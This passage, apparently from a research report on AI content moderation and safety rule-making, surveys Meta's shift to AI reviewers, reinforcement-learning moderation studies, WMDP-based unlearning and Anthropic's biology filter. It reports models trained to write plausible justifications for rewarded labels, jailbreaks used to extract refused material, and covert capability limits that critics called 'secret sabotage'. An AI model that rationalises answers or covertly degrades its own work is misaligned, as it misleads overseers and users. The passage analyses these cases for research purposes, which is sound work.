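A language model therefore drafted many of the "how" rules the experiment tested. One of them treats a woman visibly wearing a sports bra as sexual content. That is a strange rule for a platform where people post photographs from a run, though it may be sensible for an image classifier to detect. The details improved the models' scores despite such flaws, so Bluesky's real instructions might have helped more. The experiment didn't include a version written by specialists, so it can't show how much their judgment would add.

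Lay readers can also judge most of the nine categories. The annotators upheld every "porn" label they checked and 94% of the "nudity" labels. Intolerance is harder to judge because lay annotators may not recognise coded phrases.

Models have done worse when a post's wording reveals less about whether it meets a criterion. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, asked models to apply one criterion at a time. In a set of online comments, GPT-5.2 found 94% of those with offensive wording but only 33% of those with harmful intent. These percentages are approximate because the reference labels came from GPT-4.1's scores.

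Models also struggle with rules that depend on local knowledge. *PluRule*, the source of the Reddit comments that Mazzoni and Failla used, covers 2,885 rules from 1,989 communities. Models did better on common rules, such as those on civility and self-promotion, than on rules particular to one community. GPT-5.2's best score, with the surrounding discussion included, was 57.7%, compared with 50% for always answering that a comment broke no rule.

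## Language models in place of reviewers at Meta

The researchers who compared models with Bluesky's moderators had to work from outside the company. Meta has run similar comparisons internally since at least 2025 and cites the results as its reason for replacing many of the people who review posts on Facebook and Instagram.

### From product reviews to posts

Meta first gave AI a large share of a different kind of review, the risk assessment of new features. Human assessors checked whether each feature could violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread toxic content, and had to approve it before launch. Meta began to change this in the spring of 2025. Allyn and Bond (2025) reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, citing internal documents, that the company would soon automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually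 get an instant decision, with a list of risks and requirements. The team would then confirm for itself that it had met the requirements.

Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and auditing the results, but the documents showed it was also considering automation for youth risk, AI safety and violent content. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected that most engineers and product managers are not privacy experts, and that some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises. Under the new process, the product team normally decides whether to ask for a human review. The team is unlikely to ask for one because of a danger it hasn't noticed, even if a specialist might notice it.

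That same week, Meta wrote in its quarterly integrity report that language models were starting to outperform people "for select policy areas". It was also using them to clear posts that it was "highly confident" broke no rules, so that reviewers could concentrate on posts more likely to break them.

On 19 March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would extend more advanced AI enforcement across its apps "over the next few years" and rely less on outside contractors. These contractors include Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta promised to introduce each system only once it consistently outperformed existing methods. People would still make the highest-risk decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and on reports to the police.

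The change came faster than "the next few years" suggested. In June the Financial Times reported that language models had already replaced about half of all requests for human review. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that Meta aimed to replace more than 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. According to the newspaper's sources, cited in Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), Meta's main motive was to save billions of dollars to help pay for its AI investments. Meta denied this and said the models did better work.

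Some people who know the work disagreed. In September, a former Meta trainer told the Irish Examiner that human reviewers remained essential (Burne, 2026, *Former Meta trainer warns AI content moderation will not keep children safe*). In November, Meta employees gave the Guardian a more detailed account (summarised in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). They said that the AI systems missed nuance, particularly outside English, and wrongly removed posts, and that users now found it harder to get such mistakes corrected. One employee had tried to contact several teams about a problem but learned that Meta had disbanded them.

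Other teams had become "skeleton teams", but published summaries disagree about how small they were. Harrison Dupré writes that some were down to two-thirds or half of their former staff. According to bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), some had lost half or two-thirds of their staff.

### What "13% fewer mistakes" could mean

Meta replied that, in its latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. The June reports had included the same two figures. At that time Meta was telling staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, so the figures may come from tests of a model Meta has since replaced.

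Even taken at face value, the reported gains are modest. Meta put the precision of its enforcement at about 90% in 2025, according to Social Media Today. Suppose human reviewers were equally precise and removed 1,000 posts, 900 of them correctly. Models that found 10% more violations and made 13% fewer mistakes would remove 990 posts correctly and 87 wrongly, raising precision to about 92%.

The average could also be accurate even if the employees are right about smaller languages. Suppose 90% of the reviewers' mistakes involved posts in a few major languages and 10% involved posts in all the others. If the models made 20% fewer mistakes in the major languages and 50% more in the others, the total would still fall by 13%. An employee who handled complaints in one of the smaller languages would see moderation getting much worse. Meta says its new systems cover the languages spoken by 98% of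 people online, whereas the old ones covered about 80 languages. But a system can cover a language without judging it well, and the 13% and 10% figures are averages that are not broken down by language.

The average may conceal similar differences between categories. Most of the successes that Meta described in March involved deception. Its systems stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, none of which a review team had caught, and helped cut user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by more than 80%. They also found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. If the 13% average includes solicitation and that result held up, the improvement elsewhere must have averaged less than 13%, and in some categories the models may have done worse than people. Software can check many signals at once to establish whether an account really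 belongs to a celebrity, which is a question of fact. But a reviewer may need to be familiar with both the country and the joke to decide whether a joke about a politician is a threat.

A more basic problem is who decides what counts as a mistake. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) explains that the company compares the models' decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers". It also trains the models on past decisions by human reviewers. If those experts misunderstand something, a model that has learned the same misunderstanding will pass the test. Under Meta's old rule on "shaheed", for example, an experienced reviewer and a model would both have removed the complaint about a road, and the test would have recorded no mistake. Employees who complain about wrongful removals may be judging posts by what their authors meant.

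Meta's published precision figures depend on human labels too. Meta acknowledges that labellers sometimes make mistakes, and says it may have two people review a sample, with a third to settle any disagreement. Changes in labelling can also affect the statistics. In 2025 Meta reported more nudity and graphic violence on both platforms, and more bullying on Facebook, but attributed the increases largely to changes in reviewers' training and procedures, which had altered how they labelled the samples.

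Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that the company is also using AI to help estimate how much violating content remains on its platforms. If similar models both remove posts and estimate what was missed, posts that use a coded phrase none of the models recognises will be neither removed nor counted. The report puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of everything posted in a quarter, but with hundreds of billions of posts, that could still mean hundreds of millions of mistakes.

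The evidence on the employees' side is also limited. The employees are a small number of anonymous insiders, some of whom have watched colleagues lose their jobs, and they probably see far more complaints than correct removals. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, more than six times the previous monthly rate. But the group can count only the cases it learns about, and its 2026 total includes more than two months before the March announcement. The total also doesn't show how many takedowns were mistakes or how many involved AI.

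To settle the dispute, Meta would have to publish error rates for each language and category and identify the model it tested. People who do not enforce Meta's rules would need to label a random sample of posts, including some that no system had flagged. Those labeling political posts would need to know the country concerned. Meta would also have to report how long wrongly removed posts stay down, because a test of individual decisions can't measure the effect of disbanding the team that used to correct mistakes.

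### How few expert labels a model can learn from

In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Meta researchers Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain why expert labels are scarce. Policy staff first label a few hundred examples to define the right answers, then spend about two months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. Many labels need several rounds of correction, each adding several weeks. Going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and costs at least ten times as much. At 300 a week, 20,000 labels would take more than a year.

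The team compared two ways of using these labels. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce labelled answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes several answers to the same example, an automatic system scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The researchers tested both methods on three unnamed moderation tasks drawn from Meta's real content, using small open-weight models from the Qwen family.

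Reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples (661 for one task, 200 for another) often matched or beat supervised fine-tuning on tens of thousands. The main measure was recall at 90% precision, the share of violations a model catches when engineers set its threshold so that nine in ten of its flags are correct.

The method scores each answer against the model's other answers to the same example:

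A = (R − μ) / σ

Here R is the answer's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. (A tiny constant added to σ prevents division by zero.) Training makes an answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. If all the answers get the same reward, A is zero and the model learns nothing from that example.

On one task, reinforcement learning raised a fine-tuned model's single-attempt accuracy from 72% to 82%. Liu and colleagues tested whether the model had gained new ability or was choosing better among answers it could already produce. Their results fit the second explanation, since the model more consistently gave correct answers that it had previously given only some of the time. This helps explain why so few labels can be enough.

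Experts still matter a great deal under this method because they write fewer labels, so each one has more influence. If 10 of the 200 examples a model learns from are mislabeled, 5% of them are wrong, whereas a set of tens of thousands would dilute the same 10 errors.

### Explanations written to fit the answer

When the researchers rewarded only correct final labels, the models' reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and often contained little more than "true" or "false". Factual errors in the reasoning appeared to become rarer, but mainly because there were fewer statements that could be wrong. Liu and colleagues point out that moderation has no "safety compiler" to check whether each step of an argument follows from the policy, the way a compiler checks code for certain errors.

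Fine-tuning the model before reinforcement learning kept the explanations longer and better organised, but they contained more claims that the policy did not support. The model increasingly wrote plausible justifications for the label that training rewarded. Such a justification may be worse than no explanation for someone handling an appeal, because it can make a wrong decision look well founded.

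To counter this, the team combined four rewards with equal weight:

R = ¼ (R_accuracy + R_format + R_length + R_rubric)

The first rewards a correct label, the second an answer in the required format, and the third an explanation of suitable length. For the fourth, a language model or human annotators check the reasoning against a rubric, a list of criteria for the task. If the task is to decide whether two profiles match, one criterion might be whether the reasoning compares their pictures correctly.

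The results on one task were as follows.

| Rewards | F1, Qwen 3 8B | F1, Qwen 2.5 VL 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and format | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Accuracy, format and length | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| All four | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The rubric seems to have helped both models, but the size of the effect is uncertain. For Qwen 3 8B, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.38 to 0.60 without the rubric and from 0.51 to 0.71 with it. Both models still had a precision of only 0.54 with all four rewards, so nearly half of what they flagged broke no rule.

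The rubric also brings expert judgment back into training, because somebody has to decide what good reasoning about a post must consider. A specialist in Arabic could require the model to check whether "shaheed" is part of a street name. Without that check in the rubric, an explanation that ignores the possibility can still get full marks. A language model grading the explanation may also accept an argument that a specialist would reject.

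Liu and colleagues describe another problem that affects which posts reach a human. A reasoning model has usually stated its conclusion in its written reasoning before it gives its label, so the probability it assigns to that label is nearly always close to 0 or 1. A platform can't use these probabilities to identify uncertain cases and send them to an expert. One remedy, running the model several times and averaging the results, raised recall at 90% precision by up to five percentage points on one task. The other, having the model make a first decision, answer narrower questions about the evidence and then decide again, raised recall at the same precision from 5% to 59% on another task.

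### The 76 examples the model always got wrong

The researchers then tried to reduce the number of examples further. Before training, they had Qwen 3 8B judge each of 677 examples six times. It was right every time on 566 "easy" examples and wrong every time on 76 "hard" ones. On 61, its answers varied. These groups add up to 703, not 677, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The researchers then trained the model on different combinations of the three groups.

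| Training examples | Number | F1 | Area under precision–recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 677 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Without the hard ones | 601 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Easy ones only | 566 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Only those with disagreement | 61 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The last column summarises precision and recall across all thresholds. These scores aren't comparable with those in the experiment on rewards, where the same model reached an F1 of only 0.61 on the same task.

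Liu and colleagues write that removing the hard examples consistently improved performance, but when they removed only the 76 hard examples, F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.86, a difference well within the margin of error. The model did better only when they also removed the easy examples. The experiment therefore suggests that the model could do about as well without the 76 examples, which is still surprising given how much their labels cost to produce.

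The researchers suggest that hard examples may give noisy or unstable signals during training. Some of the labels could be wrong because a reviewer misread a post or because policy staff changed a rule after the reviewer applied it. Liu and colleagues report that expert labels often need several rounds of correction, so some errors probably remain. If most of the 76 labels were wrong, dropping them was sensible.

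The labels may also have been right and the model wrong. When the model disagrees with a trained reviewer six times out of six, the post may well depend on something only the reviewer knows, such as a new slang term or an unwritten exception. In that case, the filter discards the 11% of examples from which the model could learn the most and keeps mostly examples that the model would have labeled the same way anyway.

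The similar scores with and without the 76 examples don't show which explanation is correct, partly because the model may learn almost nothing from these examples even when they are included. If all the model's answers to an example are wrong, they all get the same accuracy reward, so that reward doesn't push the model towards the right label. The other rewards can still vary, and might even favour a well-organised argument for the wrong answer. As training changes the model, it may start to get some of these examples right and learn from them.

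A better test would be to have experts relabel the 76 examples without seeing the original labels or the model's answers. At the rate Liu and colleagues give, this would take less than a week. If the experts reversed most of the labels, Meta could discard or correct them. If the experts confirmed the labels, they could explain what the model had missed and add it to the written policy. OpenAI used disagreements between GPT-4 and its experts in this way in 2023. Meta's filter sorts examples only by whether the model's answers match the labels, so it can't distinguish labels that are wrong from labels that reflect something the reviewer knew and the model missed.

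### The Oversight Board's inquiry

The Oversight Board's four co-chairs responded to Meta's March announcement within days, in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues hoped the new systems would wrongly remove fewer posts, find more violations and work better in languages with little training data. They also welcomed the chance to spare human reviewers some of the worst material.

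They also hoped that users would get better explanations of moderation decisions. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that someone would have to check whether those explanations reflect the policy and the post.

The co-chairs warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They were concerned about bias and invented claims, and about whether Meta could correct its systems quickly enough in a fast-moving crisis. They also worried that language models would in effect determine what people may say without necessarily prioritising human rights. They called for independent oversight and regular audits of actual performance, and urged Meta to publish the results of tests of the models across cultures and conflict zones, which would help show whether the 13% average hides worse moderation in some places.

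On 1 October 2026, the Oversight Board opened an inquiry into how companies should use language models for moderation. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) asks for public comments on how these systems compare with human reviewers and older classifiers, how outsiders could audit them, and when they should pass a case to a person. The Board plans to publish guidance for the whole industry.

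The Board will draw on early access to Meta's new enforcement system, which may let it examine errors that outside researchers can't see. But Meta granted that access in confidence, so the Board may not be free to publish the error rates by language and category that would help settle the dispute between Meta and its employees.

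## A topic name as the whole specification: unlearning without experts

Meta's reinforcement learning still needed a few hundred expert labels. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different task, removing dangerous knowledge from a language model, and tries to do it without any experts. Its method needs only the name of a domain, such as "biosecurity".

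Researchers call this kind of removal unlearning. Developers normally train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get round the refusal. A model that has really lost the knowledge can't reveal it, however cleverly someone asks. Retraining a model from scratch without the dangerous texts would be far too expensive, so researchers adjust the finished model using two collections of text. The forget set represents what the model should lose, and the retain set represents what it should keep. Training minimises a combination of two penalties:

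total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The number α sets how much weight the method gives to preserving other knowledge.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced a widely used method called RMU. It works on the model's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads each token. If h(t) stands for the activations at one layer for token t, and h₀(t) for those of the original model, then

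forget loss = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the forget set

retain loss = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the retain set

Here u is a fixed random direction, and c sets how far along it the method pushes the activations. The forget loss drives the activations on hazardous text towards a meaningless target that the model's later layers can't use. The retain loss penalises any change to the activations on ordinary text. Neither formula defines the hazard, so in unlearning the forget set is most of the specification.

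### What the WMDP specialists decided

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a test of 3,668 multiple-choice questions, with 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemical security. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000, or about $55 each.

They began with threat models, which describe the stages of an attack and where a language model might help. For biology, they asked outside biosecurity experts which research areas to cover and settled on six, including dual-use virology and the history of bioweapons. For cybersecurity, they focused on how attackers find and exploit software weaknesses, because that stage is often the hardest.

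The specialists also had to decide what to leave out, because a public test full of weapons instructions would help attackers. They wrote questions about knowledge that borders on or leads up to the most dangerous material. They mostly avoided defensive knowledge, such as biosafety protocols, because a model that forgot it would be less useful to people trying to prevent accidents. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. For biology and chemistry, two more experts judged whether each question was too sensitive to publish, and lawyers reviewed the test against US export rules.

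The team built forget sets for biology and cybersecurity but did not try to unlearn chemistry. They were unsure whether the gain in safety would outweigh the loss of general ability.

The forget sets seem to have taken less expert work than the test. The biology set consists of research papers, including those the specialists used to write the questions. For cybersecurity, the team searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for about 20 phrases. A language model then rated each passage from 0 to 10 for practical detail about attacks, and the team kept those that scored at least 9. Later papers call this set "expert-curated", although a model following a written policy made the final selection.

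On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, RMU cut accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2% and on the cybersecurity questions from 44.0% to 28.2%. Random guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a large collection of exams in academic subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

That average hides serious damage to the subjects closest to the hazards. Zephyr's accuracy on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, close to chance, and its accuracy on computer security fell from 65.0% to 45.0%. College biology lost only five points. Li and colleagues had collected ordinary biology papers for the retain set but used Wikipedia articles instead, because RMU worked better when the forget and retain sets were very different. The retain set therefore probably did little to protect introductory virology. They suggested that developers give approved users, such as virology researchers,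 access to the original model.

RMU may also hide knowledge more than it removes it. When the team trained an unlearned model on the cybersecurity forget set, the model recovered what it had lost, so RMU doesn't protect open-weight models.

### From a domain name to 20,000 sentences

Zhu and colleagues kept the existing unlearning methods and replaced only the forget set. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write a kind of textbook in stages:

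1. The model names ten subdomains of the domain.
2. For each subdomain, it writes 20 bullet points for each of four audiences, from elementary school pupils to PhD students. This makes 800 bullet points.
3. It writes five textbook chapters on each bullet point, or 4,000 in total.
4. A program splits the chapters into sentences and keeps the 20,000 longest.

To compare forget sets, the team defined a utility score:

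U = −½ S_f + ½ S_r

S_f is the percentage change in accuracy on WMDP's questions, and S_r is the average percentage change on three general tests (MMLU, school mathematics problems and trivia). For example, unlearning with the experts' biology set cut the WMDP accuracy of Mistral-7B from 67.5% to 28.0%, a change of −58.5%. Its general scores rose by 0.3%, so U was about 29.4. With the synthetic textbook, WMDP accuracy fell by 52.9% and general scores fell by 9.9%, so U was about 21.5.

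Those figures come from an unlearning method called RR. The team also tested two other methods, RMU and ELM, and repeated everything on Llama 3 8B.

| Model and method | Biosecurity, experts' set | Biosecurity, textbook | Cybersecurity, experts' set | Cybersecurity, textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, RMU | 24.5 | 22.4 | 19.7 | 19.5 |
| Mistral, RR | 29.4 | 21.5 | 2.0 | 20.3 |
| Mistral, ELM | 18.8 | 13.5 | 13.9 | 14.7 |
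| Llama 3, RMU | 28.4 | 15.5 | 18.1 | 17.3 |
| Llama 3, RR | 26.3 | 21.4 | 22.9 | 22.6 |
| Llama 3, ELM | 7.4 | 12.6 | 13.5 | 9.8 |
| Mean | 22.4 | 17.8 | 15.0 | 17.3 |

In biosecurity, the experts' set did better than the textbook in five of the six comparisons, some by a wide margin. In cybersecurity it did better in four of six but had the lower mean, because the model's score on school mathematics fell from 50.2% to 3.7% when the team used the set with RR on Mistral. Without that pairing, the means would be 17.6 for the experts' set and 16.8 for the textbook.

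The maximum possible U differs between the two domains, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Mistral answered only 41.5% of the cybersecurity questions correctly before unlearning. If it dropped to guessing and lost nothing else, U would be about 20, compared with about 31 in biosecurity. With RMU on Mistral, both sets scored almost as high as possible in cybersecurity, so comparing them there isn't very informative.

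The textbook structure helped in biosecurity. Mean utility fell from 17.8 to 14.2 when GPT-4o-mini wrote chapters directly from the domain name, without subdomains, audiences or bullet points, and to 8.7 when it only listed key facts. Human collection doesn't guarantee quality. A cybersecurity dataset that another team had scraped from write-ups of hacking competitions averaged 4.3, far below the synthetic textbook.

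The method did best on the Harry Potter novels, which the team included as an example of copyrighted material. The synthetic textbook beat excerpts from the books in all six comparisons, with a mean of 28.1 against 15.9. The name "Harry Potter" is close to a complete specification because it refers to a well-known set of books, and a developer who wants a model to forget them doesn't need to separate dangerous facts from useful ones.

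### What "biosecurity" leaves undecided

In ordinary use, "biosecurity" means protection against biological threats, but the WMDP specialists selected mainly offensive knowledge under that heading. In their prompts to GPT-4o-mini, Zhu and colleagues asked for an engaging textbook suited to its readers' age and did not distinguish offensive from protective knowledge.

The paper prints two samples from the biosecurity set. One recommends involving indigenous peoples in biosecurity decisions. The other, evidently written for children, describes how people in different cultures stay healthy, for instance by drinking tea. The two cybersecurity samples are about learning from security incidents and sharing warnings between organisations. All four are the sort of harmless or defensive text that a specialist would want a model to remember, though they can't show what the other sentences contain.

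Such text can make a model fail questions about dangerous virology, probably because unlearning methods are imprecise. RMU removed introductory virology even when specialists chose the papers in the forget set, so texts on roughly the right subject may be enough to disrupt the whole area. If so, a model can get a high score by losing harmless and harmful knowledge together.

The study measured only part of this damage. For biosecurity, it reported scores on MMLU's college biology and college medicine exams but not on virology, which had the largest losses in the WMDP experiments. For cybersecurity, it reported scores on computer security, which fell sharply with both kinds of forget set. Llama 3's score dropped from 77.0% to between 29% and 51% with the textbook, depending on the method, and to between 23% and 37% with the experts' set, so careful selection of what to forget evidently didn't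 protect the neighbouring subject.

The utility score, U, barely reflects losses like these. Zhu and colleagues also tried a forget set made by filtering existing texts for biology. Combined with RR, it reduced Llama 3's accuracy in college biology from 74.3% to 29.4%, but U was 22.9, higher than the textbook's 21.4.

### The experts' test behind the comparison

The method builds its forget set without experts, but experts supplied the WMDP questions on which every utility score depends. This probably put the synthetic textbook at a disadvantage in biology, because the experts' forget set included papers that the questions came from. Some of the gap between 22.4 and 17.8 may reflect that overlap.

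The team also used the questions to choose which results to report. Unlearning methods have adjustable settings, such as how strongly to change the activations and how long to train. For RMU, the team tried 18 combinations of settings with four random seeds each, and averaged the three runs with the highest utility. A developer who had only the name of the domain could generate the same 20,000 sentences but would not know which of the 72 resulting models to use.

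The team made one check that didn't use WMDP. They showed two language models pairs of passages, one from the textbook and one from another forget set, and asked which was more relevant to the domain. The models usually picked the textbook, even over the experts' biology papers. This is weak evidence that the textbook covers the hazard, because the models may have picked whichever passage was closer to the topic name. A chapter that introduces biosecurity to schoolchildren is more obviously about biosecurity than a technical paper on one virus.

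### Forget sets that match what a model knows

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Domains to Instances*, objected that language models' judgments of relevance can be biased. They measured how far each set's texts were from the domain's name in a numerical map of meaning. The textbook was closer to "biosecurity" than the experts' papers were (a distance of 29.7 against 44.4). But when they used each set for unlearning on Llama 3, the experts' set removed more of the knowledge that WMDP tests, so closeness to the name was again a poor guide to how well a set would work.

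They also tested a new kind of synthetic set, written by the same model that will undergo unlearning. The model first lists important points about the domain and writes about them. The researchers then use jailbreaks to get material it would normally refuse to produce, and add answers it seems to have memorised. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's questions after unlearning, where lower is better. Before unlearning, Llama 3 scored 71.1% in biology and 47.2% in cybersecurity.

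| Method | Biology, experts' set | Biology, textbook | Biology, model's own | Cyber, experts' set | Cyber, textbook | Cyber, model's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.4% | 33.0% | 26.5% | 26.3% | 27.2% | 28.6% |
| ELM | 32.2% | 60.2% | 29.3% | 27.1% | 45.3% | 33.9% |
| OBLIVIATE | 32.1% | 59.2% | 24.4% | 25.7% | 28.0% | 26.5% |

Unlearning with the model's own texts removed more biology knowledge than unlearning with the experts' set, but less cybersecurity knowledge. Xu and colleagues attribute the cybersecurity result to Llama 3's weaker knowledge of the subject, which made its texts less faithful. But the model apparently knew things about cybersecurity that its texts left out, since the experts' set removed more.

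Such comparisons also depend heavily on the training set-up. Using ELM on the same Llama 3 model, Zhu and colleagues found that the textbook worked better than the experts' biology set: accuracy was 45.0% after unlearning with the textbook and 56.7% with the experts' set. The later study found the reverse, with a gap of 28 points.

A forget set can omit things a model knows or include things it never learned. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested both errors with facts about invented authors, so that they could control what the model knew. For each of 20 authors, they taught the model ten facts and withheld five others. They then applied gradient ascent, a simple unlearning method that makes chosen answers less likely, to five of the ten facts.

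The model's average probability for the right answers fell from 0.995 to 0.312 for the five facts in the forget set. For the five the researchers left out, it fell to 0.624, about the same as for facts about unrelated authors (0.658). So the method weakened the model's memory generally, but the targeted forgetting did not spread to other facts about the same person. Adding the five facts the model had never learned to the forget set did further damage, lowering the probability for unrelated authors to 0.412.

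The experiment identifies a risk for any forget set that an outside model writes, although invented biographies are very different from virology, and RMU seems to spread forgetting too widely where gradient ascent spread it too little. GPT-4o-mini may include facts that a smaller model never learned and omit some that it did. When Kim and colleagues had a language model freely recall facts about the invented authors, the target model had never learned 91% of the items. With their own method, which questions the target model repeatedly and discards answers it doesn't give consistently, the share was still 54%.

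Having a model write its own forget set doesn't always help. In Zhu and colleagues' biosecurity tests of their textbook method, Mistral's utility score was 29.0 with its own texts, nearly as high as with the experts' set, and 21.5 with GPT-4o-mini's. But Llama 3 scored only 12.7 with its own texts, compared with 18.1 with Mistral's and 21.4 with GPT-4o-mini's.

### Safety guidelines from a category name

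A category name can also be the starting point for written rules. In *SHARD*, Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) wanted models to give more useful answers to sensitive questions without becoming less safe. Supervised by a philosophy professor, they wrote 11 general principles. One main source was John Stuart Mill's argument that society may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others.

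The team then gave the principles and the name of a harm category, such as "privacy and property", to two language models, which wrote guidelines for that category. A philosophy professor who didn't know which model had written which set found both reasonable and preferred GPT-5.4's, which were more precise. A model following these guidelines restates a sensitive request as a legitimate question the user might have, then uses that question to improve its original answer. The team then trains the model on the improved answers.

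The approach worked well for most of the models tested. Before any training, a language model judge preferred Qwen3.5 27B's revised answers on 70.1% of one set of prompts and its original answers on 3.7%. The judge found the revised and original answers equally safe.

The guidelines deserve only part of the credit. On the English prompts from a second dataset, the judge preferred the revised answers at the following rates:

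| Version | Qwen3.5 9B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|
| General principles and category guidelines | 65.3% | 76.6% |
| General principles only | 46.2% | 65.4% |
| Neither | 62.2% | 70.3% |

The category guidelines clearly worked better than the general principles alone. But both models did almost as well with no guidelines, and on the first dataset the smaller model's revised answers won more often without guidelines (57.5%) than with them (48.5%). Most of the benefit seems to come from giving the model a second attempt.

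Manoranjan and colleagues kept an expert at the beginning and end of the process, which required few resources. But the expert was a philosopher, trained in general principles. Whether advice on illegal drugs or self-harm would protect the person who asked is a clinical question, and the study didn't compare the guidelines with any written by a clinician. The judge's standard of helpfulness also came from a language model. Its choices matched those of the majority of crowd workers on 75.5% of a small sample of comparisons.

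### A new domain with no expert test

Research on unlearning still relies on the specialists' work from 2024, which has no equivalent for most harms. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) presents a new method but uses WMDP's texts as its forget set and WMDP's questions as its test.

Suppose a developer wants a model to forget how to commit financial fraud and enters "financial fraud" as the domain. GPT-4o-mini might well write chapters on how banks detect fraud and how customers can recognise a scam. With no expert test available, the developer has GPT-4o-mini write one from the same topic name. The questions cover the same topics as the chapters, so the unlearned model fails them, which the developer sees as an excellent unlearning score. But the model has become worse at warning a pensioner about a fake call from the bank, and it may still be able to write a script for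 such a call.

A fraud investigator would probably notice the problem after reading a few dozen of the sentences. They could also judge whether unlearning is a sensible approach. The WMDP team decided against unlearning for chemistry, whereas the textbook method would run on "chemical security" as it would on any other topic name.

The specialists also provided evidence that their public questions were a reasonable substitute for questions about the truly hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues kept a private set of more dangerous biology questions and found that unlearning also reduced accuracy on those. Building such a set for a new domain requires people who can recognise dangerous questions and be trusted with the answers.

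A useful test could be much smaller than WMDP. On 200 questions with four options each, a model guessing at random will score within about six points of 25% in 95% of attempts. That is precise enough to show whether accuracy has dropped from 65% to 30%. At WMDP's average cost per question, 200 questions would cost about $11,000, though building a threat model would take as much work as it does for a larger test.

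The developer would also need questions on what the model should still know, just as expert-written tests of biology refusals need to include legitimate requests. MMLU happens to include exams in virology and computer security, which is how the WMDP team discovered the damage to the model's knowledge of both subjects. For fraud, an investigator would first have to identify the neighbouring subjects, such as consumer advice and auditing, and then write the questions.

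## Biology: the safeguards on Claude Fable 5

Governments have long defined biological danger with lists that specialists draw up. The US health and agriculture departments list "select agents", the viruses, bacteria and toxins that a laboratory may hold only under federal rules. The Australia Group, an association of governments that coordinates export controls, keeps a similar list. Such lists work reasonably well for physical material, because a vial either contains a listed virus or it doesn't.

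A list of dangerous agents works much less well for a chatbot. Someone seeking dangerous help may not name any agent, while a student who asks when smallpox disappeared names one of the most tightly controlled viruses in the world. Meta's list of dangerous organisations caused similar trouble for people discussing politics in Lebanon. Some dangerous toxins are also medicines. Several countries tried to make a weapon from botulinum toxin, and doctors now use tiny doses of it to treat migraines.

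Lists also cover only what specialists already know about. The *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US security non-profit, describes this objection to a Senate bill that would make DNA suppliers screen their orders. The bill relies on comparing orders with known sequences, which may miss new agents designed with AI. The alternative is to judge what a sequence would do, but *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that nobody can yet predict this reliably.

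### From a constitution to a filter

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bases its biology filter on a written description of topics instead of a list of agents. This description, which Anthropic calls a constitution, is a set of rules about which biology content to block and which to allow. It is separate from the better-known constitution that sets out how Claude should behave. A language model uses the rules to write synthetic examples of both kinds of content, and Anthropic trains a smaller model on these examples. The resulting classifier checks what users ask and what Claude writes.

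Unlike gpt-oss-safeguard, Anthropic's filter learns the rules only through its training examples. This makes it fast enough to run on every request, but it needs retraining whenever the rules change. A badly worded rule can also shape thousands of training examples before a specialist reads any of them.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If its filter flagged a request in one of Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answered instead. Developers who used Fable 5 through its programming interface got a refusal unless they had turned on a similar fallback, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*.

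Anthropic made the switch visible so that users could notice mistakes and complain about them. It had also placed covert limits on some of the model's capabilities. Goldman (2026) reported on 10 June, in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, that the company had walked these back after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage".

### What the filter caught at launch

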